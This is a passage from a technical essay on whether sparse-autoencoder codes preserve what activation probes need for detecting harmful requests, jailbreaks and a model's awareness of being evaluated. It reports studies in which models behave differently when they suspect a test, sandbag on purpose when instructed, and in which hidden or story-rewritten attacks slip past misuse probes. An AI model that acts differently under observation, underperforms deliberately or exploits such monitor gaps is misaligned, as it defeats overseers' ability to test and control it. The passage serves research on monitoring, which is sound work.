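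Suppose the code probe catches all n harmful requests in a test. If its true miss rate were p, the probability of seeing no misses in n independent requests would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95 percent confidence, the miss rate is therefore at most about 3/n. The operator in the first section, who could accept missing one harmful request in a hundred, would need about 300 harmful requests with no misses. A limit of 0.1 percent would take about 3,000. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same limit would then take about 4,700.

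These requests must be independent draws from the population the claim covers, so 100 rewordings of each of 30 requests do not count as 3,000 draws. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, finding 3,000 harmful requests in ordinary traffic means searching about 30 million requests. Testers can write harmful requests much faster than that, but the bound then applies to requests like the ones testers write.

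The same calculation can bound how much worse a probe on the code does than a particular probe on the activation. The auditor counts the harmful requests that the activation probe catches and the code probe misses. If there are no such requests among n harmful ones, the code probe's extra miss rate is at most about 3/n. This bound holds even if both probes miss many requests, but the auditor must set both cut-offs before looking at the results.

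### A guarantee for one distribution

A statistical guarantee covers only the distribution the test examples came from. As in the coin example, a code can stop being sufficient when the inputs change, even if the relationship between activations and answers stays the same.

Suppose an activation contains two numbers, x₁ and x₂, where x₁ is 1 if a request is hostile in tone and 0 if not, and x₂ is 1 if it asks for something dangerous and 0 if not. A request is harmful exactly when x₂ is 1, but the code keeps only x₁. In the fitting data, half the requests are hostile, and those are exactly the ones that ask for something dangerous, so x₂ always equals x₁. The code then predicts harm perfectly, and the sufficiency gap is zero. If the decoder rebuilds the activation as (x₁, x₁), the reconstruction error is also zero, so no test on this data would reveal a problem.

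Suppose that polite people later start asking for dangerous things too, and hostile people for harmless ones, so that tone and danger are independent and each value is equally common. The activation still predicts harm perfectly by the same rule, but the code predicts it no better than chance. The gap in accuracy grows from 0 to 50 percentage points, and the gap in information from 0 to 1 bit. Refitting the probe would not help, because the code no longer carries any information about harm.

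Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give the general reason. The probability of a yes for a given code is an average over all the activations that share the code:

p(yes | z) = average of p(yes | x) over activations x with code z

When the inputs change, the weights in this average change, so p(yes | z) can change even if every p(yes | x) stays the same. A covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves every p(yes | x) the same. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) likewise finds that a covariate shift can stop being one when some of the input variables are dropped.

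A probe can fail after a distribution shift even when the representation still contains the information it needs. In an example from Johansson and colleagues, the label depends on the sign of x₂, and the representation keeps only x₁. x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs in the original data and the same sign after the shift. A probe trained on the original data is then wrong every time, but x₁ still determines the label, so a few new labels would be enough to correct the probe.

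Exact sufficiency does survive a covariate shift if the new inputs contain no kinds of activation that were absent from the original data. If p(yes | x) depended only on the code for all the old activations, it still does. For an approximately sufficient code, the loss can grow in proportion to the shift. If no activation becomes more than K times as common as before, then for unrestricted predictors,

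new gap ≤ K × old gap

The bound holds because the best rule for the old data loses at most K times as much on the new data, and the best rule for the new data does at least as well. Suppose tone and danger disagreed in one request in 1,000 in the fitting data, giving a gap of 0.1 percentage points. If they later disagree in half of requests, the activations from such requests are 500 times as common, and the gap grows to 50 points, the most the bound allows.

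An auditor can notice some shifts without new labels. In the example, a probe on the activation with weights (0, 1) identifies harm perfectly, and w·e equals x₂ − x₁. This difference was always zero in the fitting data and is 1 or −1 on exactly the requests that the code gets wrong, so the per-request check on w·e would catch all of them. Adversarial inputs are the extreme case, because an adversary searching for failures can concentrate on activations that almost never occurred in the fitting data, so K has no useful limit.

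## Harmful intent: what has been measured

Researchers have to measure how much a trained dictionary loses on a real target, because they can't work it out from theory alone. The most direct measurements concern harmful intent, where a user asks the model to do or enable something harmful.

### The DeepMind study

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They wanted a practical task on which dictionaries might beat simpler methods, and chose detecting harmful requests in the presence of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training). A probe on the whole activation can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The team expected a probe on a few readable features to avoid most of these patterns and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

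The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks to harmful requests and put alarming text inside harmless instructions, such as a request to count the words in that text. A harmful request kept its label even if the jailbreak made the model comply. The researchers used 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation, and tested the probes out of distribution on another 3,850. The out-of-distribution prompts came from other datasets, including one of alarming-looking requests that models often refuse by mistake. They used jailbreaks and harmless instructions that did not appear in training.

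All the probes used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe on the activation had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 out of distribution. Probes on a single feature were much worse and failed to fit even the training set. Probes on five or more features closed most of the gap, and those on about 20 were nearly perfect on prompts like those in training. Out of distribution, they lost more accuracy than the linear probe did, although the team had expected the opposite.

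The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, whose developers had trained them on general text instead of the model's own conversations. Smith and colleagues therefore trained them further on chats, which closed about half of the gap between the feature probes and the linear probe.

The features were useful for checking the data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two training datasets, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

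### What the reconstruction lost

Smith and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the reconstruction X̂ and compared them with linear probes on X. The table shows how much worse the probes on X̂ did.

| Dictionary | Training prompts | Test prompts | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Gemma Scope, trained further on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

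The scores are presumably AUROC, the measure the team reported for the linear probe. If so, the probe on X ranks a harmful prompt below a harmless one in at most about one in 1,000 out-of-distribution pairs, and the probe on the Gemma Scope reconstruction does so in about one in 20. For linear probes, the reconstruction was almost sufficient on familiar prompts, but the drop in score from using it was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar ones. Further training on chats cut that larger drop by about a fifth. The table has no error bars, and the team suspected that its setup was noisy, so the smaller differences may not be real.

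Subtracting separate scores can hide what the activation adds to a code, as in the weapons-and-fraud example. That is not a serious concern here because the probe on X is nearly perfect, so combining X with anything else could raise its score by at most about 0.001.

The comparison used reconstructions, but an auditor would use codes, the feature values Z. Since X̂ = DZ + c, any weighted sum of the entries of X̂ is a weighted sum of the feature values plus a constant. On any one distribution, the best linear probe on the whole code therefore does at least as well as the best one on X̂. It may do better, because features outnumber dimensions and different codes can produce the same reconstruction. A nonlinear probe might also recover information from X̂ that a linear one can't use.

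The team fitted both probes only on the training prompts, so the out-of-distribution figures have another possible explanation. The reconstruction may lack the information needed to recognise harm under new jailbreaks, or it may contain that information in a form the probes' old weights miss, as in the example from Johansson and colleagues. Refitting both probes on half of the 3,850 new prompts and testing them on the other half would help distinguish these explanations.

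### The 113-task study

The comparison on 113 tasks mentioned in the first section comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether feature probes would help someone who already had good alternatives. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and deciding whether one statement follows from another. For each task, the researchers trained five kinds of classifier on activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks. They picked the best one on validation data and measured its AUROC on test data. They then repeated the process with feature probes added to the candidates.

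With plenty of balanced training data, a feature probe scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding feature probes to the candidates slightly lowered the average test score, so some of those 14 results were probably due to chance.

The researchers had expected features to help more under difficult conditions, and tried four:

- **Few labels:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
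- **Unbalanced classes:** between 5 and 95 percent positive examples.
- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped.
- **Shifted data:** eight tasks with altered test prompts, such as translations or changed spellings of names.

Feature probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of them. On the shifted data, they often did worse than logistic regression on the activation.

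One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A well-named feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. An auditor who trusted the feature's name would have expected it to work in both languages.

Every feature probe in the main tests used a short list of 16 or 128 features, which the researchers chose by the difference in averages. As the earlier examples showed, that ranking can leave out useful features, so the study measures the combined loss from the encoder and the list. Both probably contributed, since longer lists and less sparse dictionaries each improved the results.

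### Two projects in which codes did better

Goodfire built a detector of personal data for the Japanese technology company Rakuten. It labels each token of a user's message as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports that, for privacy reasons, the developers could train only on synthetic messages, but the detector had to work on real ones in English and Japanese. They ran each message through a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and fitted classifiers to its activations and to codes from a dictionary of 32,768 features.

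On real messages, the classifier on codes found more of the personal data than any of the probes on activations, and its accuracy fell much less from synthetic to real data. Rakuten deployed it. A separately fine-tuned text classifier did equally well at finding the exact boundaries of each item, and better when partial matches counted. On English-only data from the training distribution, the classifier on codes did not beat the probes on activations.

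The code evidently made the information easier for these classifiers to use. A nested comparison would show whether the activation still added anything.

A year earlier, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) had reported a smaller advantage for features in preliminary experiments on detecting prompts related to biological weapons. The researchers trained the classifiers mostly on synthetic prompts and added biology text to the dictionaries' training data. On prompts translated into other languages or encoded, the classifier on features had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one on activations. On a dataset of prompts written by people, the classifier on activations did slightly better.

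When features did worse, Bricken and colleagues added the reconstruction error e to the classifier's inputs, which closed the gap. This closely resembles the nested comparison described earlier, and it suggests that e contained information about the target that a linear classifier could not get from the code. A classifier on e alone also did about as well as one on X. That doesn't show that the code was missing anything, because shrinkage may have left a faint copy of each feature in e, as the researchers suspected.

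The features also exposed a weakness in the classifiers. One feature responded to requests for academic formatting, which happened to be common in the harmless training prompts. The researchers added phrases such as a request for a 150-word abstract to 300 harmful prompts. The classifier that used features and the one that didn't both labeled almost all of the altered prompts harmless.

### Why the results differ

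| Project | Tokens used | Features used | Rivals on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Maximum over the prompt, or the end of the user's turn | 1 to 50 | Linear probe |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Last token in the main tests | 16 or 128 | Best of five classifiers |
| Bricken and colleagues | Maximum over the prompt, or last token | All | Linear probe with the same choice of tokens |
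| Goodfire | Each token separately | All | Tree-based classifiers and attention probes |

Pooling, or combining values from many tokens, explains part of the disagreement. The highest value of a feature over a prompt shows whether a concept appeared anywhere in it. The highest value of one number in X is much less informative, because superposition mixes many concepts in that number. Comparing these highest values therefore favours features.

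Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much this matters. Feature probes that used only the last token won on 2.2 percent of tasks, and taking the maximum over the prompt raised this to 19.6 percent. The researchers then built a better rival, an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token:

score = Σ_t a_t (v·X_t), where a_t is proportional to exp(q·X_t)

Here X_t is the activation at token t, and q and v are learned vectors. When this method was included in the comparison, feature probes won on only 8.7 percent of tasks. In the DeepMind study, pooling made little difference, probably because the model gathers information about harm at the end of the user's turn.

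Pooling can't explain Goodfire's result, because its detector labels each token separately and its attention probes also did worse than the code on real data. Goodfire suggests several other causes, including a larger shift between training and test data, a relatively small dictionary and the large share of Japanese text. The choice of classifier may matter too. The best one for codes was a random forest, which makes a series of decisions, each based on one input. That suits a code in which one feature represents one concept much better than it suits activations. Goodfire tried logistic regression on activations, but another tree-based method worked better.

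### Would a complete dictionary do better?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed with Neel Nanda, a co-author of both negative studies, about what the DeepMind results meant. Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary, with readable features and nothing missing, might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than a linear probe on X. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and that if they don't, this is a limitation of interpretability in general rather than of sparse autoencoders in particular.

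A reader made a similar argument in response to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by Kantamneni and Engels. The model may not represent the target along any small set of directions at the layer tested, or the target may combine more basic concepts than a short list can hold. In either case, a probe on X can add up many weak clues that the list leaves out.

Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent is useful, so a dictionary that does badly at it is less valuable whatever the reason. Nanda would have accepted a slightly worse score, but a clear gap suggested that the dictionary had not found the right concepts. Either the model has no single concept of harmful intent, or the dictionary is poor. Nanda also thought less of dictionaries because they had failed at other tasks and have known flaws such as feature absorption.

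Marks is right about short lists, since even a sufficient code can yield a bad list. But this argument does not explain the loss from the reconstruction. If the dictionary were missing nothing, e would be 0, X̂ would equal X, and the two linear probes would score the same. The loss of 0.048 is therefore evidence that the Gemma Scope dictionary was incomplete in a way that affected this target.

Marks suggested a fairer test, in which people read the feature names and choose which ones a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three of the shifted tasks, using a language model to rank eight features by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on a logical entailment task. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift, so irrelevant features were not the main problem.

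Marks expects interpretability to be most valuable where no labelled data can separate the behaviour an overseer wants from a close imitation. For example, a model might give either the answer it believes or the answer it thinks the user believes. If the two always agree in the available data, a probe trained on that data can't reliably distinguish them. None of these studies tested dictionaries in that situation.

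### Leaving out whole datasets

A newer comparison, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), used a much wider range of attacks. Its prompts, about 105,000 in all, came from 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless prompts and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model has to process). Fomin trained each classifier on 17 of the datasets and tested it on the remaining one.

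For Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe on activations had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. On datasets left out of training, its AUROC fell to 0.912, compared with 0.838 for a probe on codes. The activations came from layer 31 and the codes from layer 27. The difference in layers probably doesn't explain the gap, since activations from layer 27 gave slightly better accuracy than those from layer 31.

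The probe on activations had the higher average accuracy, but the probe on codes was more accurate on 9 of the 17 test sets (Fomin merged two datasets). Much of the overall gap comes from one large set of prompt injections, on which the probe on activations was right 63 percent of the time and the probe on codes 26 percent. Without that set, the gap shrinks from 7.3 to about 2.4 percentage points. On another model, Gemma 3 27B, the probe on codes was more accurate overall, at 76.2 percent against 68.3 percent. Neither representation is therefore reliably better under this kind of shift.

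A linear classifier also identified a prompt's dataset more accurately from codes (96.6 percent) than from activations at the same layer (86.4 percent). Eleven of the 17 test sets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can do well in training by recognising the dataset. The dictionary thus made it easier to use information that a probe should ignore. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28 percent for Llama and 44 percent for Gemma lost at least half their weight when Fomin removed one of the datasets from training. But deleting those features on Llama barely changed the AUROC, so they can't be the whole explanation.

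Mei and Ma fitted linear probes on codes from two models to detect harmful requests, then changed the context or format of each request. Features that kept changing across versions of a request contributed about twice as much to the change in the probe's score as the features with the largest weights. A reviewer who looks only at the features with the largest weights may therefore miss the ones that caused a wrong decision.

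Probes on activations have serious weaknesses too. When HarmBench was left out of training, Fomin's probe on activations caught only 43 percent of its harmful requests at the standard cut-off, and the probe on codes caught 36 percent. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that linear probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUROC on later versions of the same models. But on an independent set of prompts, they flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless requests that sounded harmful. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that linear probes can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The near-perfect score in the DeepMind study is therefore not typical of linear probes on unfamiliar data.

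### Probes in production

Google now uses activation probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Ordinary probes failed on long prompts. When the researchers hid such requests among code in prompts close to the model's limit of about a million tokens, a linear probe that averages over tokens missed 99 percent of them. A 100-token request is only one ten-thousandth of such a prompt, so it hardly affects the average.

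A linear probe that instead took the highest running average missed fewer than 2 percent of these attacks, but it flagged 14 percent of harmless long prompts and 75 percent of harmless conversations about security. The researchers' preferred probe passes each activation through a small neural network, computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten tokens, and takes the highest result. Although they trained it only on short prompts, it missed 3 percent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of harmless long prompts.

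This probe had a slightly higher weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash judging each prompt, but it cost less than one ten-thousandth as much. Sending Gemini the 8 percent of prompts the probe was least certain about gave a lower error than either method alone, though the error bars were wide. The probe missed 42 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. It also flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary coding requests, seven times the rate the operator in the first section would accept.

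There are often few examples of a new kind of misuse. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this problem using probes for spam and dishonest answers. With ten or fewer positive examples, adding hundreds or thousands of negative ones raised the average AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 compared with training on equal numbers of each. Adding positive examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse.

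The main comparison by Kramár and colleagues included no probes on codes. Their preferred probe is nonlinear and combines many tokens, so the DeepMind comparison of linear probes on X and X̂ doesn't show whether a code could replace the activations that probe uses. A nested comparison using this kind of probe on long prompts and new jailbreaks would answer that question.

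## Situational awareness: a target without a settled label

Reading a prompt is usually enough to decide whether a request is harmful, but not to tell whether a model has recognised a test, because that also depends on the model's internal state.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is running in. One part of this is evaluation awareness, which a model has on a given prompt if it recognises that the prompt belongs to a test and not to ordinary use.

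### Why the label is missing

Sufficiency needs a target Y, which here is whether the model took a prompt for a test while working on it. Nobody can observe this directly. Asking the model changes the input, since the question hints that the prompt may be a test. An answer given afterwards doesn't show whether the model had already taken the prompt for a test before being asked.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute in which two measures of evaluation awareness moved in opposite directions between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the institute asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified test contexts 45.5 percent of the time, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 brought up the possibility of a test unprompted only 2.3 percent of the time, down from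 11.0 percent.

Researchers therefore use stand-ins they can observe. The easiest to obtain is whether the prompt came from a test. This gives every prompt a label, but a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request. It may also mistake a real user's message for a test, particularly if the user is trying out jailbreaks.

Another stand-in is whether the model's output states that it is being tested. Usually a second language model checks the transcript for such statements. This misses any recognition of the test that isn't put into words.

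Auditors can also run the same request under two framings and look for a change in behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,587 pairs of prompts on a small reasoning model, which flatly refused 16.5 percent of requests framed as real and 10.7 percent of the same requests framed as hypothetical. But a model that behaves equally well in both settings shows no change, however confidently it identifies a test. Opposite framings can also both lower compliance. Across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests was 18.0 percent with no framing, 12.2 percent when the prompt called the situation real, and 13.2 percent when it said that a grader would assess the response.

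### Sufficient for one stand-in but not another

Suppose an activation records three independent fair coin flips. F is 1 if the prompt has the format of a benchmark question, S is 1 if the model suspects a test, and H is 1 if the request is harmful. Suppose also that:

- the prompt really is a test exactly when F = 1
- the model says it is in a test exactly when S = 1
- the model changes its behaviour only when S and H are both 1

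A code that keeps only F is sufficient for the source of the prompt. It contains no information about what the model will say, so a probe that uses it to predict the statement is wrong half the time. A code that keeps F and S is sufficient for both the source and the statement, but it loses half a bit of information about the change in behaviour. The best prediction of that change from this code is wrong in a quarter of cases, as in the earlier example with A and B.

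A statement would be a safe substitute for suspicion if it depended on the activation only through suspicion. For example, suppose the model mentions the test with probability 0.1 whenever it suspects one and never otherwise, whatever the topic or format. Then

p(says so | X) = 0.1 × p(suspects | X)

A code that determines one of these probabilities also determines the other, so it is sufficient for statements exactly when it is sufficient for suspicion. But lost information would be much harder to detect from statements. If the activation reveals suspicion perfectly and the model suspects half of all prompts, a code that carries no information loses 0.69 nats about suspicion but only 0.036 nats about statements.

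Training can easily break this condition. If a developer discourages a model from mentioning tests in some kinds of conversation but not others, its statements will depend on the topic as well as on suspicion. A code could then be sufficient for the statements but not for suspicion, or the reverse.

### Probes built from contrasting prompts

Most probes for evaluation awareness use the difference between two average activations. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, applied this method to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For one training set, the researchers asked the model whether it was aware of being evaluated, filled in "yes" or "no" as the answer, and subtracted the average activation at one answer from the average at the other. They built probes from six training sets at each of 80 layers and tested them on part of the Situational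 Awareness Dataset, which labels prompts by source.

The best probe from each training set had an AUROC between 0.642 and 0.829. The probe built from yes/no answers reached 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best layer using the same prompts. The probe labelled some real users' requests as tests when they resembled maths problems from a benchmark, which suggests it responds partly to how a prompt looks.

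Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used the same kind of probe on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They report that the signal grows with model size according to a power law. They measured the signal as the distance of the probe's AUROC from 0.5, so a probe that ranked prompts backwards, with an AUROC of 0.2, counted as much as one with 0.8. They left Qwen models, whose signal did not grow with size, out of the main analysis, citing anomalous results and possible exposure to benchmarks during training.

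Nayan and colleagues found no such pattern when they probed 35 models from seven families on the same dataset. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters had the highest AUROC, 0.860, while Qwen3-14B reached about 0.70. They probed no models above 14 billion parameters, so a trend could still appear in larger ones, but the power law looks doubtful as a general rule.

The best layer was typically a little before the middle of the model, at a median relative depth of 0.46. The researchers then tried steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs. Steering at one layer barely changed how well three models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, moving the AUROC of their answers by at most 0.017. In a fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering at three layers together lowered the AUROC by up to 0.123 and changed the success rate of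 harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. Random directions had no such effect. Both the model and the number of layers differed, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered. Also, a probe may read a signal well at a layer where adding that signal doesn't change the output.

### Recognising a test or recognising a format

Benchmark questions often look different from ordinary messages, so a detector can do well by recognising the format. Nayan and colleagues checked this with 5,733 prompts that paired each format with each purpose. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct classified ordinary transcripts with an AUROC of 0.676, but its AUROC on these prompts was 0.508. Probes on ten Gemma models did better, with AUROCs between 0.631 and 0.752 at the best layer. Choosing the best of 25 or more layers inflates those figures, since the average across layers was close to 0.5 for most models.

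The kind of probe also matters greatly. On reworded prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a logistic regression on the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct identified the source of the prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.98, although the model's own accuracy fell as low as 34 percent. A difference-of-averages probe on the same prompts stayed near chance. Even the logistic regression's result doesn't show that the model had concluded it was in a test, since the subject matter of a prompt may be enough to reveal its source.

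Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures related to evaluation awareness across their models. Only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. Models that were better at identifying test transcripts changed their responses to harmful requests less when the framing changed (a rank correlation of −0.79). Their ability to identify test transcripts was almost uncorrelated with how well a probe could read the source from their activations (−0.11).

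### Probe scores and statements

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared probe scores with what models say, prompt by prompt. They built probes for six models from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the text described a real user or an evaluator. At the best layer, every probe separated real conversations from questions in the MASK honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7.

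They then sampled three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and another language model scored each response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting to the test). At least 93.9 percent of each model's responses scored 0. The mutual information between the probe score and this rating was below 0.04 nats at every layer.

That figure is weak evidence against the probes, because statements this rare leave little to predict. In Nemotron-49B, only 0.17 percent of responses scored above 0, so the rating's total entropy was about 0.014 nats. In the earlier example, even a perfect reading of suspicion would share only 0.036 nats of information with statements. The comparison with random directions is more informative, because they did about as well as the probes. This suggests that the probes had little or no connection with what the models said.

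The connection may also be weak because every prompt in this comparison came from MASK, so all of them were tests. A probe that had mainly learned to tell benchmark questions from conversations would have no such difference to detect here. Adding real conversations would make the comparison more informative.

Steering along the same directions did raise the average rating, by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B and about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. At full strength, however, the added vector was as long as an average activation, which is far larger than the variation between ordinary prompts. Steering this strong can have a large effect even along a direction that predicts very little about unmodified responses, so its success is poor evidence that a probe along that direction measures the target well.

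### A model trained to mark suspected tests

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing label by building a model organism, a model trained to have some property so that researchers can study it. They first trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign to their answers whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. Further training removed most discussion of tests and the sign from the model's reasoning. The sign in the final answer then served as a label for each prompt, and the reasoning rarely revealed what that label would be.

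How often the sign appears depends on what the model is told about testing. On HarmBench, it appeared in 5 percent of answers when the system prompt only identified the model as a member of the invented family, in 94 percent when the prompt also announced an evaluation, and in none when the prompt denied one.

The researchers tested ten linear probes on four sets of prompts, reading the activation just before the model began to reason. They had built all the probes from the original model, without using the sign. The best one had a median AUROC of 0.661, with large differences between prompt sets:

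| Prompts | AUROC of the best probe |
|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.850 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 |
| Triggers (prompts meant to arouse suspicion) | 0.527 |
| EvalAwareBench (a benchmark for evaluation awareness) | 0.512 |

The BBH score is weak evidence of awareness, because those prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Four other probes, built from contrasting pairs of prompts, had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, and all four were below 0.5 on real conversations. One of them used a direction from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Two methods that translate activations into words had medians of 0.717 and 0.632.

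These results show that existing probes transfer badly to this model, but the activation may still contain the information. A probe fitted to the sign itself might do much better, just as a few new labels could fix the probe in the earlier example from Johansson and colleagues.

The sign is also a narrow stand-in. It appeared on 99.7 percent of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but rarely on harmful requests. Across prompts, it was associated with the original model's remarks about test-like questions (a rank correlation of 0.42) but not with its remarks about the intent behind a request (−0.09). To check whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a safety test, an auditor needs a label for suspicion about intent.

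### Dictionary features in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* contains the most detailed use of dictionary features on this target. The researchers compared an early version of the model with the final one and looked for features that had become more active on tests of misaligned behaviour. Four looked relevant and were labelled "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". The researchers found six more by other means, including one labelled "Living in a simulation or dream". None of the ten labels describes an AI system noticing a test, so an auditor has to infer the connection.

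The researchers then suppressed each feature by steering against its direction in 100 invented scenarios where the model could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 wrote in more than 80 percent of cases that the scenario looked like a test, and it never took the unethical action. Suppressing any of the ten features, or any of four directions built from contrasting prompts, reduced these remarks. Some of these interventions also raised the rate of unethical actions, to at most 8 or 9 percent. Steering with ten random features of the same strength reduced the remarks less and produced no unethical actions.

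The results with random features make it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. But the effect varied between tests. Unethical actions rose to only a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research and stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Anthropic also could not rule out that some of the directions mix awareness of being tested with ethical behaviour.

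A study of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, gives another reason for caution. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 percent. Steering with dictionary features recovered up to a quarter of the lost accuracy, while steering with the study's probes recovered less than 5 percent. But a feature labelled as Japanese emoticons recovered about 22 percent, so the effect may have had little to do with the features' apparent meanings. Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83 percent of the loss.

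Results for later Claude models also differ. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that suppression in Opus 4.5 made remarks about tests less common but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. Hua suggests steering at several layers until the remarks disappear, which would give more confidence that unspoken awareness had gone too. A reader replied that this might only make the model less willing to say controversial things, while awareness continued to influence its behaviour.

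Anthropic again used dictionary features in its assessment of Opus 4.6. According to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing representations of evaluation awareness made the model somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful system prompts. This may be because the model recognises misuse partly by considering whether it is in a test, in which case suppressing that awareness would also damage a useful safeguard.

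According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic monitored training transcripts with dictionary features, including some for evaluation awareness. To suppress that awareness, it instead used directions built from contrasting prompts. *Evaluation Awareness*, another part of the summary, reports that suppression made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

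None of these suppression experiments tests sufficiency. Steering along a feature's direction leaves the reconstruction error e in place, so it can't show whether e contains further information about awareness. Steering can show that a direction influences behaviour, but a code that includes that direction could still omit others that matter.

The Sonnet 4.5 card also includes an experiment closer to what an auditor would need. The researchers ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each of the 100 scenarios and used feature values to classify the responses. The features modestly separated responses that mentioned a test from those that didn't. The features also weakly predicted whether the model would behave unethically in responses that didn't mention a test. Both effects were weaker when the researchers used only the prompt.

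That last result is limited because all ten runs of a scenario have the same activations before the response begins, so no classifier that reads only the prompt can explain why the runs differed. A classifier on the raw activations would have the same limit, but the card gives no score for one. The low scores could therefore reflect randomness in the responses, a poor choice of features, or information the code lost.

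### Comparing codes with activations

None of these studies compares a probe fitted to codes with one fitted to codes and activations together for evaluation awareness, so they don't show whether a dictionary is sufficient for any version of this target. Nayan and colleagues came closest, in a small experiment on Gemma-3-1B-Instruct. They looked for dictionary features aligned with their probe and found no cosine similarity above 0.20. Most of the features that differed strongly between tests and real use responded to formatting. One exception responded to statements, but it was active mainly on tests in benchmark format, where its average value was 12.3. Its average on tests in a casual style was 0.04, so an auditor relying on it would miss nearly all of them.

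The code can preserve the probe's direction even when every individual feature has low similarity to it. If 25 features were at right angles to one another and each had a similarity of 0.20 with the probe, a weighted sum of them would reproduce the direction exactly, because 25 × 0.20² = 1. A better check is to compute w·e, the part of the probe's score that the reconstruction misses, as described earlier for fixed probes. This check needs no labels, which is useful here, but it covers only the chosen probe, and the probes above don't reliably measure awareness.

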